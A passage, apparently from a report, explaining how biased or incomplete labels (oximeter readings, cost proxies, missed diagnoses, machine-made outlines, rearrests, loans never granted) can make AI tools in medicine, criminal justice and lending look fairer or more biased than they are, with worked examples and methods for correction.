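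The reference standard is the oxygen saturation of an arterial blood sample, which is harder to obtain. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) compared oximeter readings with this standard. On average, oximeters read 1.71 percentage points too high overall, 2.60 points too high for Black patients and 2.47 points too high for Asian patients. At high readings, the average error was 0.93 points larger for Black patients than for white patients, and the difference grew as readings fell. For Hispanic and Native American patients, the error was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than for white patients. Subtracting a fixed amount for each race would not solve the problem, because the error depends on the oxygen level.

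These readings can affect both an AI tool and the test used to evaluate it. A tool that takes them as input will tend to rate a Black patient as healthier than a white patient with the same blood oxygen. If the test set also uses oximeter readings to decide who had low oxygen, the test will repeat the mistake. For example, a Black patient with a true saturation of 88% might have an oximeter reading of 90.6%, which is 2.6 points too high. If the test defines low oxygen as a reading below 90%, it will count an alarm for this patient as a false positive and score a tool that raises no alarm as correct.

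*Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022), for example, describes a model that estimates oxygen from a person's breathing, without touching the skin. The developers used oximeter readings as the "ground truth". In those readings, Black participants had higher average oxygen than white participants. The model's predictions differed less between the two groups, and the developers took this as a sign that the model corrects or reduces the oximeter's bias.

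A model that predicts blood oxygen from breathing may be more accurate for Black patients than the oximeter readings it was trained on. If breathing reveals little about skin colour, the model can't learn to reproduce the oximeter's extra error for Black patients alone. But when the predictions are scored against the oximeter, each such improvement counts as a mistake. Similar average predictions across racial groups also don't prove that the model is more accurate, since the groups' true oxygen levels might differ. Comparing the predictions with oxygen levels in blood samples from some of the participants would settle whether it is.

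Biased readings do not always change treatment. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used two large intensive care databases to estimate how much racial differences in oximeter error affected the use of invasive ventilation (a breathing machine connected through a tube in the airway). It found a minimal effect, contrary to earlier work. The study covers one decision in a setting where staff watch patients closely. A tool that acts on the reading automatically could behave differently.

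### Progress on oximeters

The FDA recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but did not require it. A team led by Johns Hopkins researchers later searched the agency's clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review reported that only 25% of summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Some manufacturers may have done the tests without mentioning them, so a hospital could not tell from a summary that omits them whether they were done.

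In January 2025 the FDA proposed stronger advice in a draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. The agency would like studies to include more participants and to assess skin tone in two ways, by eye against a standard colour scale and by calculation from a measurement of the skin. Devices that perform comparably across skin tones could carry a prominent statement on the label. Van Alstin reported in *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters* that the agency expected to finish the document later in 2025, but the FDA's website still listed it as a draft in April 2026. Even a final version would not be binding.

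Medtronic has announced FDA clearance for an oximeter processor that it designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Better devices will improve future records, but hospital databases will still contain years of readings from older oximeters. Those records often don't include the patient's skin tone or the oximeter model, so a developer who trains on them can't simply correct the readings.

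### Scoring a tool against several measures

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with the care-management tool by checking its scores against outcomes other than the one it predicted. Evaluators can do the same for other tools. They should write down what the decision is for before they look at which outcomes are in the database. Then they need several measures relevant to that purpose, preferably recorded by different people or instruments for different reasons. These could be diagnoses, blood tests, blood pressure and emergency visits for medical need, or supervisors' ratings, sales and customer complaints for job performance.

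For each measure, the evaluator compares people from different groups who have the same score. If the groups match on cost but differ on diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure, cost is the first thing to investigate. The comparison doesn't require a full new dataset. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that a sample too small to train a model on can still help developers decide which inputs to keep, and the same sample could be used for this test.

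Some warning signs may appear before anyone builds a tool. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations, recommends that dataset publishers explain how they produced each label and highlight labels at high risk of bias, including proxies. It gives health-care cost as an example of a proxy and lists instruments that perform differently between groups as a source of error. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) offers a statistic, AEq, based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients in the care-management data, AEq differed between Black and white patients by 0.47 when the label was total cost (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). When the label was chronic conditions, the difference was not distinguishable from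 zero (−0.04 to 0.16). Among lower-risk patients, however, AEq differed significantly by race for every label, so a small difference in one group of patients doesn't show that a label is unbiased in general.

Evaluators who rely on a single measure can also do harm when they try to fix a failure. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) trained a model to predict cost from the synthetic care-management data without using race. At the same score, white patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race as an input made the costs roughly equal but widened the gap in chronic conditions, because the model then lowered Black patients' scores to match their lower costs. An evaluator who checked only cost would think the change had fixed the model.

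### Is every alternative a proxy too?

Critics can object that a count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. A condition is recorded only if a doctor diagnoses it, and diagnosis depends on access to care, just as cost does. If the alternative measures are also biased, a disagreement between them and cost shows only that at least one measure is wrong.

An imperfect measure can still be useful if its errors do not depend on group. Mhasawade and colleagues considered measures that are affected by the true outcome, as a blood test result is affected by disease. Suppose that people with the same true outcome have the same distribution of results whatever their group. If the groups' results then differ at the same score, their true outcomes must differ too. If the results do not differ, the true outcomes may still differ, because a noisy measure can hide a real gap. In a simulation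 with 10,000 people, the noisier of two unbiased measures showed the smaller gap.

The diagnosis records may understate the gap in illness between Black and white patients, which would strengthen the case against the tool. Black patients in Obermeyer's sample made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so doctors had fewer chances to diagnose them. But Black patients also made more emergency visits and spent more days in hospital, where doctors also make diagnoses. Blood pressure readings don't depend on a diagnosis, and at the same score, Black patients' systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) was 5.7 mmHg higher. For bias in the measurements to explain the whole pattern, diagnoses, blood pressure readings and several different blood tests would all have to exaggerate illness in Black patients.

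The objection still applies when all the measures share a cause. A patient who never sees a doctor has low costs, no diagnoses and no test results, and so will appear to need no care on every measure in the hospital's database. More measures from the same database won't help. An evaluator would need data from outside it, such as a health survey that also reaches people who avoid hospitals. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs at least one unbiased measure, and that it is unclear whether anyone could identify the biased ones without it. To decide which measure to trust, an evaluator has to know how people and instruments produced the records.

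Some disagreements about labels are really about what a programme should do. Avoidable cost is a sensible label if the aim is to prevent expensive emergencies, but a count of active conditions makes more sense if the aim is to help people manage chronic illness. In the retraining experiment, 21.0% of the highest-scoring patients were Black when the label was avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it was active conditions. More accurate data would not settle which aim is right. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that every audit name the proxies a tool uses and explain why they represent the tool's social goal. A regulator could then question the choice of label before looking at how well the tool predicts it.

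## How can faulty test labels make a biased tool look fair, or a fair one biased?

Even when a dataset measures the right outcome, some of its labels will be wrong. A radiologist may overlook a small pneumothorax, or the police may never find out who committed a burglary. If such errors are more common in one group's test labels, they can make a biased tool look fair or a fair one look biased. The effect depends largely on whether the tool tends to fail on the same people whose labels are wrong.

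### When the tool and the labels err independently

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B. In both groups, 200 people have the disease, and the tool finds 86% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the people without it. Group A's records are complete, but doctors failed to diagnose 30% of the cases in group B. Suppose also that the tool finds these undiagnosed patients at the same rate as the diagnosed ones.

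The recorded cases in B are then a fair sample of all its cases, so measured sensitivity is still 86%. The false positive rate changes, because the test counts undiagnosed patients as healthy. If *p* is the true prevalence of the disease, *t* the true sensitivity, *f* the true false positive rate and *m* the share of cases missing from the records, then

measured false positive rate = [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pmt*] / [(1 − *p*) + *pm*].

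The denominator is everyone recorded as healthy, both the truly healthy (1 − *p*) and the undiagnosed (*pm*). The numerator is the people in the denominator whom the tool flags. For group B, the result is (0.04 + 0.0516) / 0.86, or 10.7%. An auditor would report that the tool wrongly flags healthy people in B twice as often as in A, although the true rate is 5% in both. More than half of B's apparent false alarms are undiagnosed patients whom the tool flagged correctly.

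Faulty labels also distort measures of calibration. At any given score, the recorded rate of disease in B is 70% of the true rate, so a well-calibrated tool appears to overestimate B's risk. The same label errors can hide a real difference between the groups. If the tool wrongly flagged 10.7% of healthy people in A and 5% in B, the measured false-positive rates would match.

Labels can also record healthy people as sick. If doctors wrongly diagnosed 5% of B's healthy people, the records would contain 40 extra "cases", of which the tool would flag two. Measured sensitivity would be 174 out of 240, or 72.5%, and the tool would seem to underdetect disease in group B. False diagnoses distort measured sensitivity most when a disease is rare, because healthy people then far outnumber the sick. With a prevalence of 1%, the same error rate would cut measured sensitivity to 19%. Missed diagnoses have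 little effect at that prevalence, since leaving 30% of cases unrecorded would raise the measured false positive rate only from 5% to 5.2%.

If the label errors are independent, an evaluator can correct for them. Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that if the known cases are a random sample of all cases, the evaluator essentially needs only to estimate how many cases remain among everyone else. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three similar correction formulas from medical statistics. All three require the evaluator to know the reference standard's error rates and to assume that its errors are independent of the tool's.

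### When they miss the same people

That assumption often fails. A tool trained on doctors' diagnoses may learn to overlook the patients doctors overlook. Suppose everything else is as before, but in group B the tool finds 120 of the 140 recorded cases and only 6 of the 60 unrecorded ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded cases | 200 | 140 |
| Recorded cases that the tool finds | 172 | 120 |
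| Unrecorded cases that the tool finds | none exist | 6 of 60 |
| Measured sensitivity | 86% | 85.7% |
| True sensitivity | 86% | 63% |
| Measured false positive rate | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| True false positive rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The tool misses 37% of the cases in group B and 14% in group A, but the audit shows almost no difference between the groups. In group B, measured sensitivity exceeds true sensitivity by *m*, the share of cases that go unrecorded, times the difference between the tool's success on recorded and unrecorded cases. Here that is 0.3 × (0.857 − 0.10), or 22.7 percentage points. The false positive rate doesn't reveal the problem either. It rose sharply in the earlier example because the tool flagged undiagnosed patients, who were counted as false positives, but here the tool flags hardly any of them.

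A fair tool can look biased if it finds the patients whom doctors miss. If it found 112 of the 140 recorded cases in B and all 60 of the missed cases, its true sensitivity would be 86%, the same as for A, but its measured sensitivity would be 80%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that errors in a reference standard can raise or lower measured accuracy, depending on whether the test and the reference are wrong about the same patients.

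Typhoid shows how wide the range can be. The usual reference test is a blood culture, which hardly ever gives a false positive but finds only about half of cases. In *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) considered a hypothetical test with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, used where 20% of patients have typhoid. If its errors were independent of the culture's, the formula above gives a measured sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 17.8%. Otherwise, measured sensitivity could be anything from 60% to 100%. In 16 real comparisons with blood culture, tests that detect the bacteria's DNA had a pooled sensitivity of 96%. This is good evidence that they detect typhoid in patients with positive cultures, but little evidence about the roughly half of typhoid patients whose infection the culture misses.

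### Two readers of one image

Tools that read medical images are especially likely to share errors with their reference standard, because the people who write the labels often look at the same image. If a lesion does not show up on an X-ray, the software and the expert will both miss it, even if they read it independently.

In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) looked for this problem in 44 studies of dental AI. Apical periodontitis is inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of the studies, the reference standard was a person's reading of the same image the software analyzed, and in one more this was unclear. Only six used an independent reference suited to detecting current disease, such as a three-dimensional scan. The sample was not systematic, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

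Ordinary dental X-rays are a poor basis for labels. In jaws from human cadavers, where researchers could examine the tissue, readers of a single digital X-ray found 27% of the diseased roots, compared with 89% for readers of a three-dimensional scan. Alkhattab and Bokhary worked out what would happen if a tool simply reproduced its human labels. Its true sensitivity would be

*S*<sub>true</sub> = *S*<sub>tool</sub> × *S*<sub>reader</sub> + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *S*<sub>reader</sub>),

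where *S*<sub>tool</sub> and the specificity come from the comparison with the reader, and *S*<sub>reader</sub> is the reader's own sensitivity. A tool with a reported sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 98% would find only 26% of the disease if readers find 27%, and 50% if readers find 55%. So if the disease is easier to see in one group than in another, a tool could score 90% in both and find twice as much of the disease in the first.

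A real tool may do better or worse than this, and a study that uses the reader's labels can't show which. One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% when checked against two people's readings of the same X-rays, but 47.9% in another study that checked it against three-dimensional scans. The first study covered 60 teeth and the second 339, from different patients, so the reference standard may not explain the whole drop. Clinicians reading the X-rays in the second study had a sensitivity of 65.3%.

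### Machine-made labels

Labelling can be even more expensive for segmentation, which means tracing the outline of an organ or tumour pixel by pixel. Many datasets therefore contain outlines drawn by another AI model. Evaluators usually compare two outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the area (or volume) the outlines share divided by the sum of their sizes. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

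*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) used 1,506 breast MRI cases, each with one tumour outline from expert radiologists and another from a machine. The machine's outlines were worse for younger women. The researchers trained a model on equal numbers of cases from three age groups, then scored its outlines against both sets of labels. With the expert labels, the average Dice score was 0.730 for women aged 40 or under and 0.770 for the oldest group, a gap of 0.040. With the machine labels, the scores were 0.694 and 0.750, a gap of 0.056, so the faulty labels made a real gap look 40% larger.

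Parikh and colleagues also compared how often each group got a good outline, defined as a Dice score above 0.8. The younger women's rate was 87% of the older women's with expert labels and 81.5% with machine labels. Many auditors treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, so slightly worse labels could have led them to flag the tool. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler" effect. Their expert labels may be biased too, since tumours are hard for radiologists to trace in dense breast tissue, which is more common in younger women. The experiment measures how much the gap changes when the labels change, but the gap against a perfect outline could be different.

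In *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026), a study of neck MRI scans, machine labels made the measured gap smaller but more statistically significant. The study used a public collection in which experts had outlined the bones and discs in about 40% of the scans and a model trained on those outlines had labelled the rest. No scan had both kinds of label, so the researchers trained a model on expert outlines alone, used it to produce a second set of labels for 76 expert-labelled test scans, and scored another model's outlines against each set. The same outlines had an average Dice score of 0.897 against the expert labels and 0.973 against the machine labels.

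The researchers ran 63 statistical tests for differences by sex, race and age. None was significant with the expert labels, but 11 were with the machine labels, all of them for age. Yet the gap between the best and worst age groups was smaller with the machine labels, at 0.6 points on a 100-point scale compared with 2.7. The tool and the model that made the labels had learned partly from the same expert outlines, so they made similar mistakes and agreed closely on almost every scan. This cut the spread of scores within groups to a quarter of its size with the expert labels, so even a trivial difference between groups could be statistically significant.

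The model scored lowest on patients aged 60 and over with both sets of labels. Juni and colleagues think this difference is real, probably because ageing spines are harder to outline, but too small to matter. Their conclusion that the model is fair is less secure for race, as only about 20 of the 76 patients were Black. The finding that the score was inflated is firmer, and it affects anyone who uses this collection. The model scored 0.947 on the full test set of 228 scans, most of which had machine labels.

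### A gap that shrinks as the tool gets worse

In the breast and neck studies, the model under test had learned at least partly from expert labels. A tool that learns from the same faulty labels as its test set can do much worse without the test showing it. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, using 30,000 photographs of faces. They left the men's outlines alone and shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women, in both the training and the test data. They kept the original outlines to calculate the true gap as well. Their score is the area the two outlines share, as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

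| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Measured gap between men and women | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |
| 100% | about 2.6 points | 21.0 points |

When half the women's outlines were too small, the measured gap was twice the true one. When all of them were too small, the test barely detected the true gap, which was now nearly four times as large. This is probably because a model can't predict which women's outlines are too small when only half of them are, so its outlines often differ from the test labels. When all of them are too small, the model can learn to draw small outlines for women, which match the test labels. Consistent errors are therefore harder to detect than inconsistent ones. A hospital where every radiologist follows the same flawed convention could get a better audit result than one where only half do.

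A faulty test set can also lead a developer to reject a successful repair. With half of the women's outlines in the test set shrunk, Parikh, Frank and colleagues adjusted the model to draw everyone's outlines in the style used for the men. This cut the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5, but the measured gap rose from 11.5 to 12.0 because the model's outlines now differed from every shrunken label.

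### COMPAS and unrecorded crime

The researchers in these imaging studies could compare the faulty labels with better ones, but in criminal justice there may be no better labels. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of committing another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. The tool's defenders answered that it was well calibrated for both groups. Both sides used rearrest to measure reoffending, but many people commit crimes without being arrested, and the chance of arrest may depend on race.

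Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked how many unrecorded offenders it would take to overturn each side's findings. This is called a sensitivity analysis, which is unrelated to a tool's sensitivity. For simplicity, they assumed that nobody was arrested for a crime they did not commit and that the records included every Black defendant who reoffended. The unknown is α, the share of white defendants who reoffended without being rearrested. They also extended the method to incomplete records for Black defendants.

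For white defendants, the measured false positive rate was 23%, and COMPAS missed 48% of those who were rearrested. Correcting the records would move the hidden reoffenders from the "did not reoffend" column to the "reoffended" column. This changes the two error rates in ways that depend on how many of the hidden reoffenders COMPAS had marked as high-risk:

- If it had marked fewer than 23% of them, the true false positive rate would be higher than measured, and closer to the Black rate. But the share of reoffenders missed would be higher too, and further from the Black rate.
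- If it had marked more than 52%, the share missed would move closer to the Black rate and the false positive rate would move further away.
- Anywhere in between, both gaps would be wider than ProPublica measured.

Under these assumptions, hidden offending by white defendants cannot shrink both gaps at once. This matters because some had argued that the error gaps were merely a by-product of different rearrest rates. If α were 0.12, white and Black defendants would have reoffended at the same rate, and for most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders, the gaps would have been larger than those ProPublica found.

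The defenders' evidence was fragile too. The measured AUC was about 0.69 for both groups, but the true figure for white defendants could be from 0.63 to 0.76 with α at 0.05, and from 0.51 to 0.84 with α at 0.12. COMPAS had also passed a calibration test that compares Black and white rearrest rates at each score level. It would have failed with 20 hidden white reoffenders if all of them had a score of 8, or with 30 when Fogliato and colleagues limited how many could be hidden at any one level. These are worst cases, and nobody knows whether the hidden offenders had those scores. A pass that depends on 20 or 30 people is weak evidence of calibration, though narrowly failing a significance test would not mean that the scores were badly wrong.

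The method can also show that a tool that looks biased might be fair. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission found that its risk tool seemed to overestimate risk for white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues built a similar score from the commission's records and saw the same pattern. If 6.9% of white reoffenders had avoided rearrest and all Black reoffenders had been rearrested, the score could have passed the calibration test.

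Whether white offenders are more likely to escape arrest depends on the crime. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to the police in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. For murder and rape, arrest rates were similar for Black and white offenders in the same state. For robbery and assault, they were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police forces that dealt with more Black offenders made arrests in a smaller share of cases. For those crimes, it would be more sensible to assume that the records miss more Black offenders and to correct in the opposite direction. The data exclude unreported crimes,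 so the question remains open even for violent crime.

### Finding out where the labels came from

The easiest check is to ask who or what produced each test label, and what information they had. Juni and colleagues recommend marking which labels in a dataset are machine-made and stating which reference labels were used for every claim of fairness. They also suggest that labels may be too close to the tool if its scores against them are both much higher and much less spread out than its scores against expert labels. Reporting the size of a gap as well as its significance would have shown that the 0.6-point difference in their study was trivial.

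Describing the labels isn't enough if they miss the same cases as the tool. Alkhattab and Bokhary found that the main guidelines for reporting medical AI studies cover how researchers set the reference standard, but not whether it was independent of the image the tool had read. A study can follow every item in the guidelines and still measure only how well the tool agrees with a person who read the same image.

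### Relabelling a sample

If better labels are possible but expensive, experts can relabel a random sample. The sample must include people whom the tool did not flag and whose records show no disease. In group B of the second example, 860 people have no recorded disease, but 60 of them are ill. An expert who examined 200 of the 860 at random would expect to find about 14 ill people, of whom the tool had flagged one or two. That is a small number, but it is enough to show that the records miss ill people and that the tool misses most of them too.

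Rechecking only the people on whom the tool and the records disagree would save money, but in group B it would uncover just the six unrecorded cases that the tool flagged and none of the 54 that it missed. Measured sensitivity would rise from 85.7% to 86.3%, although the true figure is 63%.

Experts' time is the main obstacle, since labelling one medical image takes 2 to 15 minutes, according to Gao and Gronsbell's *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025). They developed a way to get more from a small sample. Within each group, the auditor uses the expert-labelled cases to model how the chance of disease depends on the tool's score and other known facts about the patient. The auditor then applies the model to the much larger set of unlabelled cases and calculates the performance measures from the estimated chances. As long as the model includes the tool's score and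 its yes-or-no output, the estimates approach the right answer as the labelled sample grows, even if the model is otherwise wrong. In two audits of real medical data, the method cut the variance of the estimates by about half, roughly as much as doubling the number of expert labels would. It requires a random sample with enough people from each group, and correct expert labels.

When no single test is good enough, evaluators can combine several. Storey and colleagues considered counting patients as having typhoid if they had a fever and tested positive on either blood culture or a second test. In their example, this raised the reference standard's sensitivity from 50% to 74% but lowered its specificity from 100% to 88%. This could do more harm than good for a rare disease, where false diagnoses do more damage than missed ones.

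### Reporting a range

When nobody can supply better labels, an auditor can still report how much label errors could change the result. For group B, the records show 140 cases, of which the tool flagged 120, and 860 other people, of whom it flagged 46. If 60 of those 860 people are unrecorded cases, the tool flagged between 0 and 46 of them. Its true sensitivity is therefore between 120/200 and 166/200, or 60% and 83%, which is below group A's 86%. With only ten missing cases, the range would be 80% to 87%, and sensitivity could be equal in the two groups. If 54 or more are missing, the tool must be less sensitive for group B, whichever of the 860 people they are. The auditor can then ask doctors, or check a relabelled sample, to judge whether 54 is a plausible number.

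Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automated this kind of calculation. The auditor states how the labels might be wrong and by how much, and a program searches for the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure that fit the data. It reproduced the limits that Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova had derived by hand for COMPAS. In tests on 14 datasets, faulty labels most affected measures of the share of flagged people who really are cases. Comparisons of selection rates were the most robust because they don't use the labels. On the Adult census data, the researchers allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of people to be missing. With those allowances, the gap in error rates between groups could be as large as mathematically possible.

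A regulator can learn very little from a range that wide, and auditors can narrow it only by assuming more. If they assume that the chance of a missing label depends only on a person's group and true outcome, and that no label wrongly records an offence, the range for the share of COMPAS reoffenders missed shrinks to the measured value. This is the independence assumption from the first example, where it would have completely hidden the problem in group B. Fawkes and colleagues advise auditors to start with as few assumptions as possible and add the others afterwards, so they can see which ones produce the result.

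## What if outcomes are known for only some people, or changed by the tool itself?

Some records have no label because an earlier decision kept anyone from learning the outcome. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases that person. A hospital usually finds a heart attack only in patients whom a doctor chose to test. In 2017 Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the "selective labels" problem. Hospital databases can make the problem harder to notice because they may list an untested patient as having no disease, which replaces a missing label with one that may be wrong.

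The people whose outcomes are known differ from the rest because somebody chose them for a reason. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls meeting this problem as a consultant to a small-loans company. The company knew whether approved borrowers repaid, so he could check the software when it would have refused someone a loan officer had approved, but not when it would have approved someone the officer had refused.

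### A tool tested on approved borrowers

Suppose 1,000 people applied for loans. The bank approved 300 of them, and 30 of those defaulted. A new tool, run on the same applications, flags 400 people as likely to default.

| | Approved, defaulted | Approved, repaid | Rejected, outcome unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 35 | 350 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 235 | 350 | 600 |
| Total | 30 | 270 | 700 | 1,000 |

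The tool caught 15 of the 30 known defaults, so its measured sensitivity is 50%. If *a* of the flagged rejected applicants and *b* of the unflagged ones would have defaulted, its true sensitivity is

(15 + *a*) / (30 + *a* + *b*).

Both *a* and *b* can be anything from 0 to 350. If no flagged reject would have defaulted and every unflagged one would have, sensitivity is 15/380, or 3.9%. In the opposite case it is 365/380, or 96.1%. A bank with ten times as many applicants and the same approval pattern would get the same range.

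The extremes are implausible, but the measured 50% is also unreliable. Among approved borrowers, 30% of the flagged and 6% of the unflagged defaulted. If rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same two rates, *a* is 105, *b* is 21, and the true sensitivity is 120/156, or 77%. The measured figure is lower because the bank had already rejected most of the people the tool would flag.

Selective labels can therefore create a gap in measured sensitivity between groups. Suppose a second group of 1,000 applicants is identical to the first, but the bank was more lenient and approved 200 flagged and 400 unflagged applicants. At the same default rates, 60 flagged and 24 unflagged borrowers would default, so measured sensitivity would be 71%. An auditor would report 50% for one group and 71% for the other, although the tool finds 77% of defaulters in both.

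### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. The simplest version labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Other versions use a model trained on approved borrowers to label the rejected applicants, sometimes after raising the predicted risks. Reweighting gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble rejected applicants.

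Most of these methods assume that outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, the bank's decision was unrelated to whether they would repay. This is plausible if a computer made every decision from the recorded data, but less so if loan officers overruled it because of something they noticed at an interview. Some methods, such as the Heckman model from economics, allow decisions to depend on unrecorded information, but they make other assumptions instead about how the decision and the outcome are related.

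Researchers can rarely check the results, because they don't know whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could check theirs because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 approved in the usual way.

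Reject inference improved the models only a little at best. A model trained on approved borrowers alone had an AUC of 0.798 on the random sample. Labelling every rejected applicant as bad cut this to 0.668. Only four of the nine methods the researchers tried did better overall than ignoring the rejected applicants. The best was their own, which labels only a carefully chosen part of the rejected group and had an AUC of 0.817.

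Correcting the evaluation made a bigger difference. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a model's AUC from approved borrowers, the estimate was typically off by 0.12. Reweighting those borrowers did no better, probably because it can't account for kinds of applicant the bank never approved. Their alternative gives each rejected applicant a probability of default, which can come from the scoring model already in use. It then draws outcomes at random from those probabilities many times and evaluates the model on all applicants, approved and rejected. This cut the typical error to 0.01.

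Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so these data suit the method well. In simulations where staff overruled some decisions for unrecorded reasons, the method became less accurate, though it was still more accurate than testing on approved borrowers alone. The method is also risky for choosing between models, because outcomes inferred from the old model favour a new one that shares its mistakes.

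### Approving some people at random

Approving some rejected applicants at random requires far weaker assumptions. In the worked example, suppose the bank approves 100 of the 700 rejected applicants at random, 50 flagged and 50 unflagged, and 20 of the flagged applicants and five of the unflagged ones default. Scaling up to all 700 suggests that 140 flagged and 35 unflagged applicants would have defaulted, which gives a sensitivity of 76%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 64% to 88%, much narrower than the earlier range of 3.9% to 96.1%.

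This results in 25 defaults, so the bank loses money and some borrowers end up with debts they can't pay. Random testing is easier to defend in medicine when the test is cheap and safe, and it would show how often doctors miss disease in patients they don't test. Randomly releasing defendants whom judges think dangerous would be much harder to justify.

### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Some variation in decisions already exists because some officials are more lenient than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this variation to compare tools with people on two observable quantities, the share of cases that are accepted and the share that are accepted and then turn out badly. Suppose a lenient loan officer approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, while a strict one approves 300 of another 1,000 and sees 30 default. An evaluator takes the lenient officer's 600 borrowers and has the tool reject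 the 300 it rates riskiest. If 20 of the remaining 300 defaulted, the tool did better than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

The comparison assumes that both officers saw similar applicants, as they would if the bank assigned cases at random. It also requires an officer lenient enough to approve people whom others reject, so that their outcomes become known. Even then, the evaluator can't learn whether the 400 applicants whom the lenient officer refused would have repaid. The result describes a combined system in which the lenient officer decides first and the tool then rejects some of the applicants that officer approved.

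Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to trials in which some officials receive AI advice and others don't. As D'Amour explains, such a trial can measure how the advice changes the officials' errors without anyone learning what the rejected people would have done. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of would-be defaulters. If the advised officials approve ten fewer people who default, they must have rejected ten more would-be defaulters. If they also rejected 25 more people in total, the other 15 would have repaid.

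A trial can't show how a tool would perform if it made the decisions alone, but the uncertainty is smaller than the range for sensitivity suggests. In the worked example, the bank and the tool would both refuse the 350 flagged rejects, so those people don't affect a comparison between the two. The uncertainty comes only from the 350 unflagged rejects, whom the tool would approve. If wrongly approving a defaulter and wrongly refusing a good borrower count equally, the tool makes fewer errors than the bank did unless at least 165 of those 350 people (47%) would default. Among unflagged approved borrowers, 6% defaulted. If a default counts as much as refusing five good borrowers, the limit falls to 65 people, or 19%. A bank could make a decision on that basis without knowing the tool's sensitivity.

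### Limiting how different the rejected can be

An evaluator can also assume that the rejected differ from the accepted by no more than a stated amount. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed this approach. In its simplest form, the evaluator compares approved and rejected people with the same recorded characteristics and sets a limit, Γ, on how many times likelier the rejected are to default. If Γ is 1, outcomes are missing at random. Otherwise, the highest possible default rate for people with those characteristics is

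rate among the approved × [1 + share rejected × (Γ − 1)].

In the worked example, suppose that rejected applicants, whether flagged or not, are one to two times as likely to default as approved applicants with the same flag status. Then between 105 and 210 flagged rejected applicants would default, along with between 21 and 42 unflagged ones, and sensitivity would be between 68% and 86%.

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, partly because some applicants turned down the bank's offer, perhaps for a better one elsewhere that the bank's records would not show. A risk score trained on the funded loans had an AUC of 0.637 if the unfunded applicants were no riskier than funded ones with the same characteristics. If they could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC was between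 0.575 and 0.705.

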